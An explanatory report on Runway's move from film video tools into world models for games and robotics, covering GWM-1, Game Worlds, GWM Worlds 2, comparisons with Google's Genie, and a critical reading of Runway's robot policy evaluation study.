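# Runway's expansion from film tools into games, robotics and simulation

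## What is a world model, and why did Runway look beyond film?

Runway is a New York company that makes AI tools for generating and editing video. Cristóbal Valenzuela, Alejandro Matamala-Ortiz and Anastasis Germanidis, who met at New York University, founded it in 2018 as a kind of app store for machine-learning models, according to Sacra, an investor-research site. Film and television became its best-known market. Fortune (2024) reported that by early 2024 studio staff were using Runway's editing tools, and that the company also had an app that turned a written description into a short video. In April 2025 the investment firm General Atlantic led a $308 million funding round in Runway. SiliconANGLE's *AI video generation startup Runway raises $308M round at $3B valuation* (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was worth more than $3 billion.

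That same year Runway began to seek customers outside film. It released Game Worlds, a test version of an interactive story product, and its executives said they were in talks with robotics and self-driving car companies. In December it announced GWM-1, a family of what it calls general world models. The idea of a world model connects tools for film-makers with the training of robots.

### What the term means

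Runway took up the idea publicly in December 2023, in a short post by Germanidis, its chief technology officer. *Introducing General World Models* (2023) defines a world model as an AI system that builds an internal picture of an environment and uses it to simulate what happens there next. Earlier world models were limited to narrow settings, such as a single video game or the view from a car. A *general* world model (GWM) would cover the wide range of situations that people meet in the real world. Germanidis described Gen-2, then Runway's video generator, as a very early and limited example that had learned some physics in order to make realistic clips but struggled with complex camera movements. He wrote that a GWM would still need consistent maps of its environment, a way for users to move around and interact, and realistic models of human behaviour.

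The idea is older than Runway's interest in it. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, traces many current projects to a 2018 paper by the researchers David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI system should learn a simulated version of its environment and practise there before acting in the real one. Researchers in this tradition can write the definition down exactly. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, treats a world model as a mapping

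$$T: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Pi(\mathcal{S})$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the environment can be in, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available actions, and $\Pi(\mathcal{S})$ is the set of probability distributions over states. Given the current state and an action, the model returns the probability of each possible next state. It returns probabilities rather than a single outcome because the same push may topple a cup or only slide it.

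Runway's 2023 definition does not require a world model to account for actions. Without that requirement, almost any good video generator might qualify, and people do use the label that loosely. *World Models* (2026), another survey, found no universally accepted definition and noted that the name now covers video systems that do not model actions. It recommends separating predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions, from generative simulators, which produce realistic pictures or sound but may offer no control. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) is stricter and does not count a system that only generates plausible future video, because a robot gains little from a predicted future that looks right but does not follow from what the robot did. Ranjay Krishna, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called video models a sort of "poor man's world model" in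 Tech Brew's *Why is everyone in AI talking about world models?* (2025).

Only the stricter sense of "world model" is useful for games and robots. Runway's later products take actions as input, so they meet that definition, at least in form.

### From a finished clip to a world that responds

An ordinary video generator takes a prompt and returns a finished clip. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps until a video is left. They work on all the frames together. Engineers call such a model bidirectional, because each frame can draw on later frames as well as earlier ones. If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the frames and $c$ is the prompt, the model samples the whole clip at once from

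$$p(x_1, \dots, x_N \mid c)$$

One of Runway's sample prompts for Gen-4.5, the video generator it released on 1 December 2025, describes a camera panning right past a pool with a man in it, a rolled-up rug, a mirror and a cooked chicken. The prompt sets the pan before any frame is generated, so the model can make the opening of the shot fit its end. A viewer who would rather look left has to write a new prompt and wait for a new clip.

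An interactive model has no such overview, because the viewer has not yet decided where to look. It has to generate video autoregressively, meaning frame by frame, with each frame predicted from those before it. It also has to accept an action $a_t$ at every step, which engineers call action conditioning. The probability of a whole session then breaks into a chain of small predictions:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_N \mid a_1, \dots, a_N, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, a_t, c)$$

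*Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) contains Runway's fullest description of this process, though for a later model. Suppose a player moves the mouse to look left. The software converts the movement into a camera rotation for the next frame. The model starts that frame as noise and cleans it up using three kinds of context: the opening image and written description of the world, which it keeps throughout; the camera movement and any other action at that moment; and a store of recent frames. Most of the old picture should slide to the right, and a strip of new scenery should appear at the left edge. If the player has never looked that way, the model has to invent scenery that fits everything else. The finished frame enters the store, the oldest one eventually drops out, and the cycle repeats. At 24 frames per second, each cycle has to finish in about 42 milliseconds. Runway's conversational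 characters, which also run frame by frame, need about 37 milliseconds of model time per frame, according to Runway's *Our Research*.

Turning back is harder because the player expects to find the same street as before, and the model can copy it only while frames that show it remain in the store. After that, the model has to rely on the opening image and the description. Runway concedes that the model's long-term memory is imperfect and that very quick rotations can degrade textures and geometry. The limited store probably explains part of the memory problem. Live play also gives up some picture quality for speed. Runway gets better pictures when somebody writes out the actions in advance, because the text can then describe what will come into view as the camera turns.

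Runway chose to build its world models with video. World Labs, the startup of Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, instead represents a scene as a three-dimensional object rather than as a series of frames, as The Deep View's *How world models became AI's next frontier* explains. A camera that turns back in such a scene should find the same geometry, because the computer has stored it.

That bet requires Runway to turn video generators into world models, which is difficult. According to *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), video generators by default lack both properties a world model needs. They are not causal, since frames depend on the future as well as the past, and users cannot control them through actions. *BiWM* (2026), which describes an open-source system, calls the change from generating clips offline to generating frames on demand the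 central technical challenge in the field.

Runway made the change for GWM Worlds 2 in two stages. It first fine-tuned its audio and video model on a format that pairs a description of the world with timed actions and camera movements. The resulting model followed instructions but was still slow and bidirectional. Further training turned it into a real-time model that generates video frame by frame, with no fixed length. Runway's account doesn't explain how this second stage was done, but *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) describes a method for a comparable system. Its developers took a bidirectional "teacher" model and restricted it so that frames within a short chunk could still draw on one another, but no chunk could draw on a later one. During training, they gave each chunk its own level of noise, which prepares a model to generate the current, still noisy chunk from earlier,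 clean ones. They then trained a "student" model that takes actions as input and runs fast enough for live use.

This approach has two drawbacks. The first is that each new frame depends on the model's own earlier output, so small errors can accumulate, and *BiWM* reports that this drift does more damage in video diffusion than in language models. The second is that the model needs data that films lack, such as a record of joystick movements. Krishna told Tech Brew that much existing video is therefore not directly usable until developers work out how the camera is moving and how the scene is changing, and encode that information into the model.

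### One video model, three variants

Runway announced GWM-1 on 11 December 2025, ten days after Gen-4.5, and used Gen-4.5 as its base. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes an autoregressive model that runs in real time and responds to camera position, robot commands or audio. In practice GWM-1 was three models, which Runway had post-trained separately, that is, given further training after the main run:

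- GWM Worlds starts from a still scene and generates the surroundings as a user moves through them.
- GWM Robotics predicts the video that would follow from a robot's actions, for developers who train and test the programs that control robots.
- GWM Avatars, since renamed Runway Characters, generates a talking and listening figure from audio.

All three generate the next frame from past frames and a control signal. They differ in the kind of signal and in the specialised data that Runway used in the extra training. "General" was therefore still an aim in December 2025, and Runway said it was working towards a single base model for many domains and kinds of action. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the output is up to two minutes of video at 1280 by 720 pixels, and that Runway disclosed no model size, training data, training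 methods or performance metrics.

The missing metrics matter because Runway made a strong claim about camera turns. It said that users of GWM Worlds can turn around and find that what was behind them is still there. Yet Runway (2025), announcing the base model ten days earlier, had listed three faults: objects could vanish after something hid them, effects sometimes came before causes (a door opening before anyone pressed the handle), and actions succeeded too often, so that a badly aimed kick still scored. The company added that these faults were particularly important for its work on world models, but it published nothing with GWM-1 to show how much the extra training had reduced them. Other developers had similar trouble. Players of Oasis, a generated game in the style of Minecraft, sometimes turned around and found themselves somewhere else, according to The Decoder's *Runway unveils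 first "General World Model" alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades*.

In *Universal World Simulator* (2025), Runway's founders argue that a video model must learn how objects move and how actions cause effects in order to predict the next frame, so with enough scale it becomes a world model. A model that understood physics would indeed predict better, but a model can also improve its predictions by learning what usually happens in footage. A kick that scores no matter how badly the player aims seems more like a result of the second kind of learning.

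Germanidis told Albergotti (2025), in *The new Hollywood*, that Runway checks its models by generating simple scenes, such as a ball hanging from a ceiling, and comparing the ball's path with that of a real one. Albergotti judged that the models still made mistakes and were far from replacing traditional physics modelling. A year later, *From Generation to Simulation* also concluded that world models in general fell well short of a rigorous simulator, with less precise control, output that was harder to verify, and poorer feedback about the state of the simulated world.

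### The case for leaving the studio

The theory had obvious commercial appeal for a company that already had a video model. Germanidis told The Deep View that great video models are the most important ingredient of great world models, and he described the new work to Tech Brew as a natural continuation of the old. If he is right, Runway can adapt one expensive base model for film-makers, game players and robot developers instead of starting a separate line of research for each. Runway did build GWM-1 by reusing its model this way, but that does not show whether the adapted versions are good enough to sell.

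The founders also gave a more ambitious reason. In *Runway’s AI transformed films* (Garfinkle, 3 July 2025), Valenzuela, the chief executive, said AI developers should be trying to simulate "how the world works" rather than the human mind. Garfinkle reported that Germanidis saw world simulation as a principle that could apply to biology, robotics and physics as well as to stories. In their December essay, the founders argued that language models learn from text, which is only a distillation of what people already know, so progress in medicine, energy or robotics will need systems that learn from raw observation. They expected simulations to become indistinguishable from reality in about five years.

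Runway's 2023 research post already had the real world in view, so the company did not suddenly invent this idea to please robot makers. Its emphasis did change, however. In *Towards a new media ecosystem with world simulators*, Valenzuela (2025) announced new funding in April 2025 and said it would support research and Runway's own film and animation studio. He presented world simulators as the basis for new kinds of media and did not mention robots. Even in July, Garfinkle called the route from Runway's products to its larger ambitions hazy. Valenzuela defended the haziness, saying that a path somebody can map in advance is already obvious and too late.

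By the end of that month the plan had possible customers. Rocket Drew reported in The Information that Runway and Luma AI, a rival video startup, were both in talks with robotics and self-driving car companies that wanted to use video models to improve their robots. The two startups had different expectations, though later accounts tended to merge them. Germanidis expected that generating video in real time, for both robotics and video games, would eventually dwarf Runway's revenue from footage for films. Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, said only that robotics would eventually be one of his company's largest sources of revenue. Neither man gave a date. Runway then hoped to reach $300 million in annualised revenue by the end of the year.

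Germanidis attributed the interest to a need for simulation, which he told Albergotti in August was "the big bottleneck" in robotics and self-driving. Developers need examples of a machine acting in the world, and collecting them with real robots is "super slow", he later told Tech Brew. Almost all recorded driving is uneventful, he told The Deep View in 2026, so it contains few of the dangerous moments when a car's software most needs to perform well. A simulator could in principle supply as many of those moments as a developer wanted.

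The argument is sensible, and people outside Runway make it too. Vincent Sitzmann, who studies such models at MIT, says in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* that robotics is the real reason Google and others put so much effort and money into them. Luma also acted on this interest by opening a robotics lab, which Capelouto (2026) reported in June 2026 in *Luma AI launching robotics lab anyone can use*. But the 2025 reporting is weak evidence of demand for Runway's own models, because nearly all of it comes from two founders with a product to sell. It doesn't name the companies in the talks, and being in talks doesn't mean they bought anything.

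Investors' support is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because Runway raised the April 2025 money under a plan for media. Clearer support came only in February 2026, when General Atlantic led another round and Valenzuela (2026) said in *New Funding to Scale World Simulation* that Runway would use the money to take world models into new industries.

Competition gave the founders a good reason to look beyond film, whatever they believed about physics, though they said less about it. OpenAI's video model Sora had made Runway's quiet market fiercely competitive "almost overnight", Fortune wrote in March 2024, when Runway was worth $1.5 billion. Google also entered the market. Runway responded by leaving the mass market to the giants and concentrating on professionals, with a Lionsgate film studio deal as its showpiece, according to Gary Rivlin's profile in The Information. Quality alone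 gave Runway little protection because its lead was small. On 30 November 2025, its Gen-4.5 model led a public ranking of video generators with 1,247 points, against 1,226 for Google's Veo 3, 1,225 for a model from the Chinese developer Kling and 1,206 for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, The Decoder reported. The points are Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. By the standard formula, a 21-point lead means Gen-4.5 would beat Veo 3 about 53 times in 100.

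Runway faced some of the same rivals in world models. Google was already building them, as was Nvidia, the chip maker and Runway investor. By the spring of 2026, Li's World Labs and AMI Labs, the new company of Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, had each raised about $1 billion. World models are also expensive to run. Odyssey, another startup in the field, needs one Nvidia H200 chip for every person using its model through its programming interface, Goldman reports, and each chip can cost up to $40,000. Runway has not published a comparable figure, but it expects most of its revenue to come from live video, so it will have to bring that kind of cost down.

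## What was Game Worlds, and did generated video games follow?

Games were the first new market where Runway had a product to show. In *Runway is going to let people generate video games with AI*, published by The Verge on 27 June 2025, Heath (2025) described an early version of the product as "quite barebones", with a chat interface that could produce only text and images. Valenzuela told Heath that Runway planned to open it to everyone as soon as the following week, and that generated video games would arrive later in the year.

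On 3 July Garfinkle still expected Game Worlds to launch that week. According to ETCentric's *Runway AI Intros Game Worlds Generator in Limited Preview*, the website went live in July, but only select journalists could log in. Runway (2025) did not announce the public beta until 21 August, almost eight weeks after Heath's preview.

### How a session worked

Anyone with a Runway account could play in a web browser. Runway supplied three games to start with: *The Last Score*, a heist; *Athena Springs*, a mystery; and *The Gallic Storm*, which was meant to teach real history.

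A player who chose the heist read the story as the software wrote it and typed replies, while one of Runway's image models illustrated events. Chat Mode looked like an ordinary chatbot, and Comic Mode gave the pictures more prominence. Runway's *Game Worlds Beta FAQ* describes a progress bar at the top of the screen and a set of "vital stats" that the player had to keep from falling too low. The software made up the story during play, so there were several ways to finish it. Players could leave and return without losing their progress, or download a transcript. The pictures used credits at Runway's standard rates.

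Players could also create their own game by entering a name and a description. They could specify the art style, genre, mechanics and conditions for winning or losing, or let the software fill in whatever they left blank. New games were private by default, but their creators could make them public. Players could "remix" an existing game into a new version.

Game Worlds was therefore an interactive story. It generated text and still images rather than simulating a space frame by frame. A player looking at a picture of a bank vault could not turn around to see the door, because each image was a new illustration. The Decoder's *Runway launches a new platform that lets users create text-adventure games* identifies the genre correctly. Despite the similar name, Game Worlds is a different product from GWM Worlds, the video model that Runway announced in December.

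Runway presented the beta as research into mechanics and interfaces, such as how a story should unfold and how a player's choices should change it, and said that real-time video would come later. Germanidis had in mind entertainment somewhere between film and games. He told Garfinkle that some of it might resemble immersive theatre, in which the plot is fixed but the audience can walk around and watch from different positions. A text game lets Runway test some of these ideas at low cost before the video is ready.

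### The offer to game studios

Runway also wanted game companies as customers. Valenzuela compared them with Hollywood, which had resisted generative AI at first and then gradually let it into more of the production process. He told Heath that if Runway could help a studio "make a movie 40 percent faster," it could probably speed up game development too. He added that game companies were moving faster than film studios had two years earlier. The Decoder's summary, that game developers were adopting AI faster than film studios, overstates this.

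Valenzuela gave no evidence for the 40 per cent figure, and the comparison with film has an obvious weakness. An editor can cut a generated clip straight into a film. A game developer can use one for a trailer or a scene between levels, but most of a conventional game consists of code, three-dimensional models and rules, which a video generator doesn't make.

In the talks, Runway also sought the studios' data to train its models, and ETCentric reported that it was offering AI tools in exchange. Game data is unusually valuable for this purpose because a game can record every button press alongside the frame that followed, and films lack such a record of actions. None of these reports names a company that agreed to share its data.

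Runway made this offer to an industry where many workers distrusted generative AI. Video game performers in the American union SAG-AFTRA were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over AI copies of their voices and movements. In the Game Developers Conference's 2025 survey, 30 per cent of developers thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, citing intellectual property theft among their reasons.

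In July 2024, 404 Media reported on a leaked Runway spreadsheet that listed thousands of YouTube videos, along with sources of pirated films, as apparent training material for its Gen-3 video model. 404 Media could not confirm that Runway had used every video on the list. Germanidis had told TechCrunch the month before that the company trained on "curated, internal datasets", which does not reveal where the videos came from. A deal with a game studio would at least involve the studio's consent, but not necessarily that of the artists and performers whose work is in the games. Valenzuela's prediction that resistance would fade, as it had in film, doesn't address their objection.

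### Did generated video games arrive in 2025?

The closest Runway came to a generated video game that year was GWM Worlds, its December model for exploring generated scenes. A user could move through a scene as a pedestrian, a drone or some other agent. The model ran at 24 frames a second and 720p resolution, according to TechCrunch's report *Runway releases its first world model*. A written prompt could set some rules of movement, such as keeping a cyclist on the ground or letting a character fly.

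Runway put gaming first in its list of uses and said that designers would no longer have to build every space by hand. But the company described no goals, opponents or scoring, and people who wanted early access had to fill in a form. Valenzuela's forecast was therefore wrong by the ordinary meaning of "video game", and came true only if walking around a generated scene counts as playing one.

GWM Worlds 2, which Runway released as a research preview on 3 September 2026, is much more like a game. It adds sound to the 720p video and lets people do more than move the camera. Its training format, which Runway calls WorldPrompt, separates what stays the same in a world from what changes. The fixed part has an opening image and a description of the setting, the characters and the "laws", which range from gravity to a character's special abilities. The changing part is a stream of camera movements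 and written actions, with a start and end time for each action. An action can apply to a character ("sweeps leaves") or to the whole scene (a dust storm rolling in).

Typing out each action is too slow for a duel, so in Runway's demo the keys trigger prompts written beforehand. The W key might stand for "The character moves forward" and a mouse click for throwing a ball. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the freedom that written actions were supposed to provide, because during live play people can use only the actions assigned to their keys. The demo also lets several people share a world. In one example, a player crosses a desert with a spear while a "director" turns the sunset into a starry night.

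Runway also suggests a slower way to use the model, in which the video plays until the player has to make a decision, pauses for the answer, and then continues. Runway has visual novels and interactive films in mind. This format would be a natural successor to Game Worlds, with video in place of the illustrations, but Runway did not mention Game Worlds when it announced the model.

### What a game still needs

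In JDN's *Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique* (2026), an interview from August 2026, Germanidis called real-time world models a new form of game engine. An engine is the program that runs a conventional game, and it does more than draw pictures. At each step it updates a record of the game, $s_t$, which holds every character's position, health, possessions and score. It then draws the picture $x_t$ from that record:

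$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad x_t = g(s_t)$$

The function $f$ contains the rules, $a_t$ is the player's action, and $g$ draws the image. When a player throws a ball at a target, the engine compares the positions of the two objects and adds a point if they touch. A player who leaves the room and comes back an hour later will find the same score and the ball where it landed.

GWM Worlds 2 generates $x_t$ directly from recent frames, the current action and the description of the world, without using the record. The model may represent some of the missing information internally, but a designer has no list of positions and scores to look up or correct. This causes problems in three areas.

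- **Rules.** The laws in a WorldPrompt are descriptions that the model has learned to follow, and nothing forces it to obey them every time. The same throw from the same spot might hit once and miss once, in a way that no designer chose.
- **Lasting state.** Older frames drop out of the model's memory, so it may forget that a player has already opened a chest. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, gives the example of someone who returns to a castle and finds an extra tower. A film-maker trying out a shot might not mind, but the designer of a persistent world would.
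- **Fair scoring.** Something has to decide whether the ball hit. Gen-4.5, the video model under the first GWM Worlds, had a tendency to let badly aimed actions succeed, and a player would soon learn to exploit that.

Runway acknowledges that getting the most from GWM Worlds 2 can require an outside program that keeps track of the world and generates actions during play, such as dialogue for a character that no human controls. Such a program could also keep score, but its record could disagree with the video. It might record a hit while the video shows a miss, unless it can also read the video reliably and fast enough for live play.

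In one small test without such help, Runway generated a world with a humanoid robot, a red flag and a blue flag, and told an AI agent which flag to reach. The agent could move the robot in only four directions. It succeeded on its first try with each flag, and again when it had to visit red and then blue. The model evidently responded to simple movements well enough for an agent to navigate. But the test involved only three short walks without obstacles or opponents, which is still far from a game that strangers would play for points.

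The Game Worlds FAQ describes progress, vital stats, and ways to win and lose, which are some of the features the video models lack. Runway has not explained how the software kept track of them, so it may have handled them as loosely as it did the story. Runway has yet to release a product that combines its story game, which has goals, with its video world, which has none.

### How Google's Genie compares

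Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has been working on the same problem with its Genie models. Genie 3, from 2025, already ran at 720p and 24 frames a second and stayed consistent for minutes, according to *Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk. The model also let users change the world with written prompts during play, a year before GWM Worlds 2 did. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Genie 3's successor on 27 October 2026, with sound and with Google's Gemini models helping to steer events.

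Google has the same difficulty with memory. *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind's product page, warns that objects can shift or vanish over time, especially in longer sessions or after several complicated prompts. It also says that interactions between several users or characters remain a research problem, and that a session can last only around a minute. Runway sets no such limit, but it has not published a measurement of how long its worlds stay coherent, so the lack of a limit is little evidence of quality. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two models.

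| | Game Worlds beta | GWM Worlds | GWM Worlds 2 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Output | Text and still images | Live video | Live video and sound | Live video and sound |
| Session length | Saved between visits | Up to two minutes | No preset limit | Around a minute |
| Goals and scoring | Progress bar, vital stats, win and lose conditions | None described | None built in | None described |
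| Access at launch | Anyone with a Runway account | Request form | Contact form | Trusted testers |

Google was quicker to provide access. It opened Genie 4 to eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, and developers can also use the model through Google's API (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

Google is also backing a more conventional approach. In October, *Google Playground and Unity Spark* (Takahashi, 2026) reported that Google was working with Unity, maker of one of the most widely used game engines, on a platform for generating 3D games. If the generated games run on Unity's engine, they will have the stored state and fixed rules that a world model lacks. The partnership suggests that Google doesn't expect Genie alone to meet game makers' needs soon.

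### What became of the beta

In April 2026, Runway's help page still had an invitation to join Game Worlds, but it is unclear whether the beta has continued since then. The updates that Runway posted between 12 and 20 November do not mention it, though nine days of updates are weak evidence either way. Since 18 November, according to Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog*, customers have been able to generate 3D models from text or pictures inside ChatGPT or Claude. This may interest game developers more than the beta did, because those who work with a conventional engine need such models.

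Runway's announcements of GWM Worlds and GWM Worlds 2 don't name any studio that has released or is making a game that runs on either model. Studios may well use Runway's video tools for artwork or trailers, but that is different from making a game that a model generates as people play. Germanidis told JDN in August 2026 that Runway was focusing mainly on robotics and video games. By October, Runway's home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, offered separate platforms for creative work, software developers and robotics, but none for games.

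## Can a video model stand in for real tests of robots and cars?

Robot developers need a simulated world in which a badly aimed grasp fails, though it doesn't have to keep score as a game might. They build policies, programs that choose a robot's next action from its camera images, and usually test a policy by running it many times on a real robot. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a team that spent 100 hours of human work on 2,500 rollouts, or single runs of a policy. It adds that nobody can return the robot and its objects to exactly the same position before each run.

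### What Runway offers robot developers

Runway announced GWM Robotics with a Python software kit that handles several camera views and long sequences. Developers can build a policy on the model, and it also has three uses as a simulator.

- **Synthetic data.** The model generates examples that a developer adds to real recordings when training a policy. One recording of an arm lifting a cup could become many, with other cups, instructions or surroundings.
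- **Policy evaluation.** The developer runs a policy inside the model in place of a physical robot. Runway had in mind vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built on models trained on images and text.
- **Comparing actions.** The model starts several times from the same situation and shows what would follow from different commands.

Synthetic data works best for changes that look much the same everywhere. The investment firm a16z gives the example of rain in Las Vegas. Cars rarely record it there, but a model trained on many hours of driving in Seattle or London could generate it.

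Germanidis explained the appeal of comparing actions to Szkutak (2025), in *Why Runway is eyeing the robotics industry for future revenue growth*, with the example of a car that could take one turn or another. Suppose a car drove straight on at a junction, and its developer wants to know what a left turn would have led to. Nobody can send the real car back to the same second, with the same pedestrians in the same places. With a video model, the developer keeps the recorded frames $h$ up to the junction, changes only the commands $a$, and compares the videos $x$ that follow:

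$$p(x \mid h, a_{\text{straight}}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(x \mid h, a_{\text{left}})$$

This isolates the effect of the turn better than any road test could. However, two runs with the same command can end differently, so a fair comparison needs many runs of each command. The recorded frames also cover only what the cameras saw. If a parked van hid the side street, the model has to generate the traffic there, and the outcome of the left turn then depends partly on made-up traffic.

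Robot makers want this kind of comparison too. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, uses its own world model to compare policies that produce different actions from the same observations. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, measured the benefit with a world model called HF-WM. At each step a policy proposed four possible moves, HF-WM predicted the short-term result of each, and another model chose the most promising. The success rate on 90 tasks in a conventional simulator rose from 27.8 to 30.0 per cent, a small gain.

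Szkutak also reported that Runway did not expect simulation to replace real-world training. So what matters is how much real testing it can save.

### How a policy runs inside the model

Take one of the tasks Runway used, putting a red cube in a green bowl. The run starts with an image of a real table. The policy $\pi$ receives this image $o_t$ and the written instruction $l$, and chooses an action, such as lowering the gripper. The world model $M$ then generates the view after that action. The policy treats the generated view as if it came from a camera, chooses again, and so on:

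$$a_t = \pi(o_t, l), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} \sim M(\,\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

After the first step, the video model generates all the new views. At the end, a person or another AI model watches the video and judges how far the robot got. The policy's simulated score is the average of these judgments over many rollouts.

Engineers call this a closed loop, and it is harder for the model than replaying a recorded series of commands. If the model draws the cube a centimetre too far left, the policy reaches for the wrong place, and the model must then show the result of a movement the real robot would never have made.

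### Runway's test of February 2026

Runway's main evidence is *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 February 2026. It compares the simulated and real scores of eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots. All the real runs used the same type of robot, a single Franka Emika Panda arm. The Runway team started GWM Robotics from the same initial conditions as the real runs and let each policy choose its own actions, producing 1,450 simulated rollouts. About ten people independently graded the robot's progress in each rollout, which gave more than 16,000 ratings.

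It used two measures, following Jain, Zhang and colleagues, in *POLARIS*. Let $R_i$ be the real score of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated score, and $N$ the number of policies. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(S_i - \bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect upward line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the mistakes in the ranking are:

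$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

A policy's rank violation is the largest gap in real scores between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is the average of these gaps across all policies. Suppose three policies score 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30 on the real robot and 0.50, 0.58 and 0.35 in simulation. The simulator has reversed the top two, whose real scores differ by 0.05. The largest violations are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, so the MMRV is 0.10 / 3, or about 0.033. The correlation between real and simulated scores is about 0.87.

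Runway's eight policies gave a correlation of 0.95 and an MMRV of 0.033. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst policies but reversed some of the six in between. Chen and colleagues say the MMRV shows that the worst error between any two policies is negligible. They misread the measure, which averages each policy's worst ranking error. With eight policies, a single reversed pair with a real-world gap of 0.13 would also give 0.033. The reversals may well have been as minor as Runway says, but the MMRV doesn't establish that.

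Runway also compared its model with PolaRiS, a system from Jain and colleagues. PolaRiS turns a short video scan of a real scene into a 3D copy and uses a conventional physics simulator to work out what happens when objects touch. For the policy types both teams tested, Runway reports a correlation of 0.986 for GWM Robotics and 0.98 for PolaRiS, with no ranking errors for either.

### How much weight the result can bear

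The 16,000 ratings make each policy's score more reliable, but the correlation still rests on eight points. The usual 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.95 with eight points runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. The same calculation for other systems that researchers have checked against RoboArena gives the following:

| System | Policies | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
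| GWM Robotics | 8 | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| WorldArena | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to above 0.99 |
| HF-WM | 6 | 0.983 | 0.84 to above 0.99 |
| PolaRiS | 4 | 0.98 | 0.33 to above 0.99 |

The intervals overlap too much to show which system is best, so Runway's lead of 0.006 over PolaRiS is not meaningful. The tests also differed. Runway simulated episodes from RoboArena itself, while Jain and colleagues ran policies in six scenes of their own and compared the results with RoboArena's overall scores. Their scenes had an average correlation of 0.83 with the matching real ones.

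Runway's better argument against PolaRiS is convenience. PolaRiS needs a scan, up to 20 minutes of human work for each new scene, and a little extra training of every policy on simulated examples. GWM Robotics needs only starting images, and a developer with hundreds of scenes to test would notice the difference. *WorldGym*, an academic world model, also works from initial frames.

*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* is the closest outside match to Runway's study. It introduced WorldArena and tested eight policies over 4,188 rollouts, using an AI judge instead of people. Jeon's *RoboWorld* (2026) reports the same correlation to three decimal places and appears to describe the same work, so it should not count as further confirmation. Results like these make Runway's figure believable, although none of these teams tested Runway's model.

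A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies differ a lot. Runway's eight policies included a clear best and a clear worst, and the simulation identified both correctly. It made its mistakes when ranking policies of similar quality, and developers often have to choose between similar policies, such as this week's version and last week's. Runway recommends ranking the candidates in simulation and then testing the top few on hardware, which allows for such mistakes.

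A developer also can't learn from a good ranking how often a policy will succeed, which a warehouse operator needs to know when deciding whether a robot is ready. If three policies score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the real robot and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in simulation, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the weakest policy scores three times as high in simulation as on the robot. Chen and colleagues say that they tested ranking and that predicting absolute success rates needs more work.

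The study covers only one arm doing tabletop tasks. Runway has trained the model on several robot bodies but had not yet extended the test to the others. It also tested its own product and did not say whether the training data included any RoboArena recordings, whereas Ma and colleagues kept every test episode out of training. Runway lists training policies with less real data as an implication of the study, but nobody in the study trained a policy on generated video.

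### When the model turns a failure into a success

The most worrying error in a simulator of this kind is showing success when the real robot or car would fail. Li, Zhou and colleagues (*dWorldEval*, 2026) gave several world models the commands from failed robot attempts and compared the generated videos with what had really happened. In one case the gripper should have missed the object, but one of the models, WorldGym, generated a successful pickup.

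Li and colleagues measured the problem by comparing frame-to-frame changes in the generated and real videos. WorldGym's error was 0.347 on successful runs and 0.650 on failed ones. For another model, Ctrl-World, the errors were 0.334 and 0.416. They blame the way developers build such models. Training on huge amounts of video strongly biases a model toward what usually happens, and the robot's commands are only a weak extra signal. Robot recordings make this worse because most of them show successes.

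Other teams found the same bias. In a small test with three tasks, *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both its world models made tasks easier than in reality. Ma and colleagues found that entries in a public competition often overestimated success.

GWM Robotics could easily share this fault, because its base model, Gen-4.5, let actions succeed too often. The February study includes a video of a simulated failure that matches a real one, in which the robot fails to move a water bottle off a chair. One example is weak evidence of how often the model gets failures right. Because the simulated and real runs shared starting conditions, Runway could have reported how many pairs ended the same way, which would be much stronger evidence.

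A simulator that overstates success may still rank policies correctly if it raises all their scores by about the same amount. But weaker policies fail more often, so the model has more failures to wrongly turn into successes. This narrows the gaps between scores and makes close rankings less reliable.

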